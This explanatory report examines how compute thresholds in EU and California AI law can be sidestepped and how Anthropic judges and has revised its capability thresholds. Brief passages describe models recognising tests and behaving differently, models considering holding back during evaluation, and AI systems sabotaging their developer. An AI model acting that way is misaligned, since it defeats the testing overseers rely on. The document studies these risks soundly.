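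Exceeding the European threshold creates only a presumption that a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations may still face the systemic-risk rules. In California, a model below the threshold is outside the definition.

### Counting modified models

Developers often train an existing model further, which is called *fine-tuning*. SB 53 adds the computation used for the original training to any the developer uses to modify the model. The AI Act also uses a cumulative total, which includes computation for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

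The law needs a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model, because otherwise any small change to a large model would make the company responsible for all of it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that one website alone lists more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

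Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so that a third is 10²⁵. A company that uses 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations for further training is 1% short and generally does not take on a provider's duties, even though that is almost enough computation to train a new model up to the AI Act's threshold. If a second company then did the same to the modified model, and each counted only its own work, the model could be trained with nearly 2 × 10²⁵ further operations without either company becoming its provider. However, the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still object.

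Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a stricter threshold of 15% for American rules. They use a published formula in which a model's prediction error is proportional to *C*^(−0.15), where *C* is the training computation. Raising *C* by 14.4% cuts the error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from chance variation. The modification in the example would cut it by about 4% under the same formula.

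Neither percentage reliably separates minor changes from major ones. The formula describes general training, but Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation.

### Capability without the training computation

Developers have good commercial reasons to build more capable models with less training, and several of their methods weaken the link between computation and capability, whether or not they have the law in mind.

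In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less training computation. A distilled model that took 4 × 10²⁴ operations might therefore perform like an ordinary one that took 10²⁵. Companies use distillation mainly because small models are cheaper to run. Pistillo and Villalobos found that the AI Act does not make clear whether the larger model's training counts towards the distilled model's total if the larger model was itself below the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

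A developer can also let a model compute for longer before it answers, which the training thresholds do not count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computation at run time can make up for roughly 100 times less training computation. On suitable tasks, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then match one trained with 10²⁶. Every answer needs the extra computation, so this makes most sense for a few valuable questions.

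Work can also be spread over several models. If one model plans a task, another writes the code and a third checks it, and each took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, their combined total is 2.4 × 10²⁵. That is above the European threshold, although each model is below it. The effect is the same as deliberate splitting, but an engineer might choose this design only because specialised models do the job better.

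### A first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that the thresholds measure risk poorly, and defend them as a way to decide which models to examine more closely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends them as an initial measure, followed by evaluation of the model itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that few companies can afford the largest training runs, and those companies can afford them only once or twice a year, so the burden on the industry is small.

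The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, objects that the European threshold encourages developers to get under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Missing dangerous models is a bigger problem than catching harmless ones, because later tests will clear the harmless models, but the dangerous ones may never reach those tests. The Commission can designate dangerous models below the threshold, but only if it hears about them.

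### Have developers stayed below?

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to be above 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024, and none was known to be above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the figures at about 30 and 2 by April 2025. It forecast, with wide margins of error, 165 models above 10²⁵ (103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148) by the end of 2028.

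These counts show that many developers crossed the European threshold, but not whether others stopped short of it. Developers had known the threshold since 2024, but the duties for models above it began only in August 2025. Many companies also do not publish their training computation, so outsiders must estimate it. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which would make any bunching below the threshold harder to see. Even with exact figures, a few dozen models would be too few for a reliable test of bunching.

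The leading developers probably have little reason to keep their models below a training threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a company that held its models at 10²⁵ operations would fall behind by a factor of four each year, which would hurt it far more than having to write safety reports. Nvidia had a stronger reason to stay under its limit, because it could not sell a chip above the export limit in China at all. The companies most likely to stay just under a training threshold are smaller developers that would end up close to it anyway, and firms modifying other companies' models, which may be able to stop at 33% of the original model's training computation with little loss.

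Developers might be able to stay under a threshold without training less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no regulator has an independent technical means of checking the training computation that developers report. A developer near the threshold could therefore report a lower figure by leaving out some preliminary runs or choosing a favourable way of counting.

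## How do AI laboratories decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold?

A developer can count the computation used to train a model, but most thresholds in the leading AI developers' own safety policies describe what a model can do, such as helping someone with a science degree to make a biological weapon. The developer writes the description, tests its own model and decides whether the description fits.

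Each policy names a dangerous ability, says the company will test for it, and lists the stronger safeguards that are due once a model has it. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which the policy calls for those safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, tighter security against theft of the model, or limits on who can use it. Companies first adopted such policies voluntarily, but the policies have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

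### Few of the thresholds are numbers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds for the company's Claude models:

- **Known weapons (CB-1).** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **New weapons (CB-2).** The model can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of this kind.
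- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on the AI system and give it wide access, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The model can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

Footnotes to the CB-2 threshold add rough quantities. The experts number in the hundreds, the team has millions of dollars, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. But the policy has no scale for how well a model must stand in for an expert.

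Three other companies' 2025 policies were similar in this respect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) distinguished "High" capability, which makes existing routes to severe harm easier, from "Critical" capability, which opens new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) called its thresholds critical capability levels and used early-warning tests to flag a model before it reached one. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) relied more on measured rates.

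| Policy | Main areas covered | Numbers in the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Research costs within a factor of 5; AI progress at twice the normal rate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | A generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
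| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | AI progress at about twice its 2020–2024 rate, as an example |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests; dishonest answers on fewer than half of the questions in a test |

All the numbers except xAI's concern AI research. xAI's limits are the easiest to check, but they measure a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so a model with very dangerous capabilities could meet them by refusing most requests. They are also fairly loose. If a model answered 1 in 20 restricted requests and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer.

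In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. A chemical company that uses LOPA has to write down an accident frequency it will tolerate, even if the rest of its calculation is doubtful. An AI developer can say which abilities call for safeguards without saying how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place. The grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, but the current version still gives no figure for the risk it will tolerate.

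### Replacing researchers or doubling progress

One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's automated research threshold is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of 5. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would presumably qualify. The factor of 5 applies only to cost, so someone still has to judge whether the models could do the work.

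The other situation is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, for which three things must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
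- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computing power only tripled, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years' improvement in one. Anthropic says that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to reach the threshold.

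The result also depends on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose a model's score on an ability index rises by 30 points in a year. If the rise without AI would have been 15 points, progress has doubled, but if it would have been 16, the ratio is 1.9 and the company is below the threshold.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing AI improvement, and a steady trend may just continue. Anthropic says this has been difficult to define.

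### Does a new model need a new assessment?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on their testing, shows how the company reached its decisions and how much of each decision was the company's own choice.

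Before any testing, Anthropic decides whether a new public model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it is, Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a risk analysis of the new model. The policy does not specify how large the difference must be. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied partly on having already assessed a stronger model. It treated the next model, Mythos 5, as an advance and assessed it afresh.

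Anthropic made a similar comparison the following month. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judged that model no more capable overall than Fable 5. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, though a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger at one dangerous task. Comparing each model with the last one analysed does at least prevent a company from avoiding analysis by improving its models in many small steps. If one model is 9% better than the last one analysed, and the next is 9% better again, the second is about 19% better than the analysed model.

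### Choosing the tests and the pass marks

Anthropic chose several automated tests of biological ability, some of them designed with outside firms, and set a score for each that it would consider notable:

| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus, first task | Above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Planning how to acquire a virus, second task | Above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the average for experts | 0.56 |
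| Designing DNA that evades safety screening, lower level of concern | Success for all 10 viruses or other pathogens | 2 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Above |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Better than an existing specialised program | Above |

None of these scores automatically determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mythos 5 fell short on two of the first four tests, which concern known weapons, but Anthropic still treated it as having crossed CB-1 and kept the corresponding safeguards. It scored 0.77 on the first task, where two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which left out small steps that earn marks, rather than to a real loss of ability. A developer trying to avoid its obligations could have used the lower score as an excuse.

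The last two tests concern new weapons, and their pass marks did less to separate one model from another. Every Claude model tested since Sonnet 4.6 had beaten the specialised program at predicting whether virus shells would assemble. The RNA test had a second, harder pass mark, which a model reached if its *average* result beat the best human. One of Mythos 5's eight attempts produced a design that beat the best human's, so it would have passed the design part if Anthropic had counted the best attempt instead of the average. Anthropic says it kept its existing measures for consistency with earlier reports, which is a good reason not to change a pass mark after seeing the results.

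### How hard did the testers try?

A test can underestimate a model unless the testers draw out its full ability, a process called *elicitation*. For most of its weapons-related tests, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because a refusal could look like a lack of ability. This version still sometimes considered refusing or holding back, but Anthropic judged that this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently from how it would in real use, which makes its score weaker evidence.

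Small differences in testing method can greatly change a model's result. If a model completes a task on 20% of its attempts, it has an 83% chance of completing it at least once in eight independent attempts. In a history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that before October 2024 some of its tests did not use basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that this had caused it to greatly underestimate its models.

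Anthropic also repeated the RNA test, giving the models 24 hours instead of two and reports on eight earlier attempts. Mythos 5 became noticeably better at predicting which sequences would do best, but predictions across the whole set improved little. A real weapons programme would have months, so the choice between two hours and 24 is somewhat arbitrary.

### Trials with experts

Anthropic put more weight on trials in which people used the model. In one, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus, a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as designing a weapon. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the others were microbiologists from outside that field.

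Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than every team that had one. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic called this the strongest evidence of CB-2 ability from any single test.

Six teams is a very small sample. If all six were equally good, teams without a specialist would take the top two places by chance one time in five. But equal performance would itself be worrying, because specialists should do better in their own subject. The trial gives some reason to think the model removed their advantage, at least on this task.

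Other trials were less alarming. Five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Specialists who tested the model found that it combined published ideas well but seldom produced a good new one. It also made overoptimistic plans and followed flawed instructions even after identifying the flaws.

### A result near the border

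Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It reached this conclusion mainly because the model lacked original ideas and had poor strategic judgement. It also gave less weight to strong test results because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and because getting the best from a model still takes expertise.

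Those last two reasons are plausible, but a company could use them to discount almost any score. Anthropic did not say what test results would be strong enough to outweigh them. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing a later model's system card in the blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company knew what result would have counted as crossing it.

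Anthropic still addressed the risk by adding filters to Fable 5 that block advanced biological research, and it offered the unfiltered abilities only to users it had vetted. It acknowledged that a determined and well-funded state would have a significant chance of getting at those abilities, for example by stealing the model. A different decision on CB-2 might not have reduced that chance. Under the July policy, Anthropic's own plan at CB-2 is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. It lists security designed to stop well-funded attackers among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

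### Who makes the final decision

Anthropic's specialists write up the evidence on a new model, and other staff comment on it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then makes the final decision. The company also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive must both approve this report, and they then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role. The board and trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

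The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it for the board's approval. The same person therefore helps set the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. As internal checks, at least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. An outside firm also reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

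Outside testers also examine some of the evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, described its work on Mythos 5.1, a successor released in September. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten working days of access to the model. METR took no payment, which removes one conflict of interest. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

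Anthropic has set stricter rules for outside reviews of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no close personal ties to anyone there. The policy also warns against reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Whether a review is compulsory depends partly on Anthropic's own judgement. The company must arrange one when a report leaves out information that readers would need to assess the risk and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to have crossed the automated research threshold. Otherwise, it has to arrange one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks.

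### An estimate of 1.97

For Mythos 5, Anthropic found the automated research threshold easier to rule out than CB-2. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and the company saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. The threshold soon became harder to rule out.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators showed progress speeding up by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

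The calculation involves too much guesswork to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), however, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, read the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

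On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a document for prospective investors, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about the company's research as a whole. The policy allows this because it covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

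It makes sense to count expectations, because by the time tests show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is finished and safeguards would arrive late. But a forecast is hard for outsiders to check, and it gives the company more freedom over when to declare the threshold met. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. That is a real danger if the worry is that AI is progressing too quickly, but withholding the evidence leaves the public unable to tell why the company made its determination in November and not in August.

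### Why companies prefer judgement

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had more fixed rules. It specified, for example, that testers should use 1% of a model's training computation for elicitation and leave a sixfold margin before the next threshold. The company replaced these with more general requirements in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also said the science was not mature enough to predict how large a safety margin should be. A rule requiring tests every three months had led staff to test often when they could have been improving the tests.

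The Mythos 5 results support part of this argument. A rule that a model crosses CB-2 once it beats a specialised program at predicting virus shells would have put several earlier models above the threshold, although Anthropic, with much more evidence, had little doubt that they were below it. By contrast, a rule based on the first virus-planning task would have placed Mythos 5 below CB-1 because it gave shorter answers.

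Anthropic also admits that relying on judgement has drawbacks. In February 2026, it said that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage for models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. In its July policy, Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It concludes that it would probably be best for third parties overseeing all the leading developers to decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

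## Have capability thresholds changed what AI laboratories do?

Capability thresholds have pushed AI companies to build safeguards they might otherwise have put off, and have also given them a reason to change the thresholds. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which has written more openly than its competitors about how its policy worked in practice. Much of that evidence comes from people who work there.

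### Filters against biological weapons

Anthropic's earlier policies tied each capability threshold to a numbered set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was required once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It combined tighter security against model theft with *classifiers*, separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones.

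Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did not yet know whether the model had crossed the threshold (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). Anthropic later called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are already available.

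When the result was doubtful, Anthropic chose the more expensive side of the threshold. The basic model of gaming predicts the opposite choice. The company also says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers in order to comply with ASL-3.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of the policy, says Anthropic's researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy had created a need for them. Many other teams then had to cooperate, he says, although most had more pressing work. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products without making the products slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partner firms that also offered Claude had to run the same classifiers. He thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have made the effort, and the whole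 system would have been easy to get around.

Karnofsky is less sure about the security half of ASL-3. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make stealing a model slow because the files are large. He considers this a fairly good bet but worries that it took attention from duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. He is also unsure whether the classifiers were worth the work.

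This is good evidence that the threshold changed what Anthropic's staff did, but it cannot show what would have happened without one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and some companies built similar classifiers, so few leading developers without thresholds are left for comparison. Companies also add safeguards for other reasons. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with extra cybersecurity safeguards, although its policy had no cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic might therefore have built the biological classifiers without a threshold, perhaps later or in a weaker form.

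The threshold led Anthropic to install classifiers, but it did not ensure that they kept working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

### Pressure to find that a model fell short

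The next thresholds in the old policy had far more serious consequences. They covered models that could dramatically speed up AI research or help a state programme develop new weapons. People inside Anthropic generally understood that such models would need protection against government-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to provide that protection in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance their models would reach these thresholds within two years.

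In the basic model's terms, the benefit of staying below the threshold was enormous, and the result was easy to move because so much depended on staff judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that by February 2026 Anthropic's models scored so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. The company therefore based its finding about AI research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

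Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure and wished it were not there.

His account of the pressure is fairly credible, since it reflects badly on his employer and he was closely involved in the work. But he had been arguing for about a year that Anthropic should remove the consequences that caused the pressure, and describing the pressure as severe strengthens that argument. His assurance that the decisions were reasonable deserves less weight, because an employee has an obvious interest in saying so and people under pressure are poor judges of whether it affected them. The testimony therefore shows that Anthropic had a strong reason to game its results. Finding out whether it did would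 require an outside team to reassess the models of that period using the same evidence.

### Six changes to the rules

It is easier to trace what happened to the thresholds themselves, because Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a list of changes. These are some of the main ones, with the company's reasons as given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and its online history:

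| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing, and no longer to stronger safeguards automatically | At the level first considered, this ability would not need ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a commitment to define tests for the next safety level before it develops models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
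| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the lower of two AI research thresholds and its commitment to hold back models without adequate safeguards | One company cannot keep the overall risk low by itself |
| May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for new weapons | It matches the danger better |
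| April and July 2026 | Two clarifications of what counts as doubling AI progress | The earlier wording could cover cases the company did not mean |

Several of these changes came shortly before the rule would have mattered. The May 2025 change took effect on the 14th, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. On 10 February 2026 the company said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the lower research threshold, and two weeks later that threshold no longer existed. The new definition of the weapons threshold took effect on 26 May 2026, and in June Anthropic released Mythos 5, the model it found unusually hard to classify as above or below that threshold.

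The timing looks suspicious, but it could also be innocent, because people tend to notice a rule's faults when they are about to apply it and study it most carefully. One test is whether the corrections all go in the same direction, as the New York teachers' corrections did. Anthropic's did not. In February 2026 it added a threshold for sabotage, and in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review. The weapons threshold became easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. The February version required a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the later version requires only as much damage. However, the later version requires the model to stand in for scarce experts, while the February version required only significant help.

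Changes to the rules that could have delayed a model were more one-sided. Those of October 2024, May 2025 and February 2026 all let Anthropic go ahead with less in place. This fits Karnofsky's account of where the pressure lay, though each change may still have been justified.

### The footnote on insiders

The May 2025 edit is a small example of how difficult these judgements are. ASL-3 security had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new footnote widened the exclusion to insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised.

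Anthropic argued that the danger ASL-3 addressed came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, which was more likely to happen if someone found a jailbreak, a reliable trick for getting past the filters, than if an employee stole the model. It added that the danger from AI research at that level came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, so it did not depend on theft.

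The argument about jailbreaks is plausible. A stolen model could still reach many people if the thief published it, but few employees could have carried out the theft. According to Karnofsky, staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably have met without the network limits it had worked so hard on.

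The edit therefore resolved an ambiguity by adopting the interpretation that was easier to meet, just before the requirement applied. The public record is consistent with Anthropic either correcting a careless sentence or lowering a standard it was about to miss. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry now include protection against malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive, but only for models that can automate research.

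### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other, which is more demanding, covers what the whole industry should do.

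Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its own uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one weakened its case, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

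GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, was at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive after examining it. It thinks that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn public attention in a way that a report disclosing high risk will not. But GovAI had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. It also notes that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and it values the new risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. It remains worried that Anthropic still largely grades its own work and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

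Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He believes the old safety levels were meant to bind the company, so that it would either keep its commitments when that became difficult or have to admit that it had not. Under the new policy, Anthropic must offer a strong argument that a model is safe, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz considers the most serious omission to be that no test result or finding automatically prevents a release, although staff must still approve it.

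Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, and that the old version included an exception if competitors did not take similar precautions. He accepts that the company was responsible for people's impression that the policy was a binding promise. He also doubts that any leading developer would pause for long because of such a policy, whatever its wording.

The critics have the stronger argument about the promise. Anthropic put the commitment in the policy's opening paragraph and the exception in a footnote. It then withdrew the commitment without saying that the conditions for the exception had arisen. Whether the withdrawal made the world less safe depends mostly on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise when doing so required sacrifice.

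### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky concludes that a target should be ambitious but achievable. In his account, people worked towards ASL-3 because it was difficult but possible. The next level seemed out of reach, so staff had to choose between long shots that would probably waste effort and ordinary improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon. When the people who must meet a requirement think it is unreasonable, he expects them to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

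Anthropic now publishes such targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was to find more ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this target on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company built an automated system and compared its results with those of the reward programmes it had run between April and September.

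Another target was to launch some unusually ambitious security research projects. Anthropic announced that it had done so on 2 April, less than six weeks after the new policy took effect, and replaced the target with more detailed ones. Launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, so an "achievable" target can be an easy one. The company sets these targets, decides when it has met them and can change them, though it has said it will try not to lower one just because it cannot reach it.

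### Requirements that depend on competitors

In October 2024, Anthropic widened its exception for cases where a competitor is careless. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. The new version applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

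Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies took competitors' models into account in some way:

| Company | How other developers' models could affect its own requirements |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones |
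| Google DeepMind | It could adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model reached the top threshold only if it "uniquely" made a disaster possible |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to tools already available, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | It considered how much a model added to public research and existing tools |

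OpenAI's clause had the most conditions. The company said it would announce any change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and go ahead only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully.

Such clauses are sensible up to a point. If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, blocking the same help in another may achieve little while costing a lot. But the company has to know what its competitor's model can do and which safeguards protect it, and companies already struggle to judge their own models and safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that each mistake could become an excuse. A company that overestimates a rival's model, or overlooks some of that model's safeguards, will wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards.

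Some risks also grow with the number of users. Suppose two companies have 10 million users each, and only one prevents its model from giving dangerous medical advice. If that company drops its safeguard because the other has none, the number of people exposed doubles to 20 million. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor's accidents had killed more people. Small increases in risk can also add up. If companies accept six successive 5% rises because each seems too small to matter, the risk ends up 34% higher.

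A clause of this kind makes the threshold depend on how other scored companies behave, so when one company relaxes its safeguards, it can give another a reason to do the same. Nobody has documented a case in which a company openly used such a clause to lower its safeguards.

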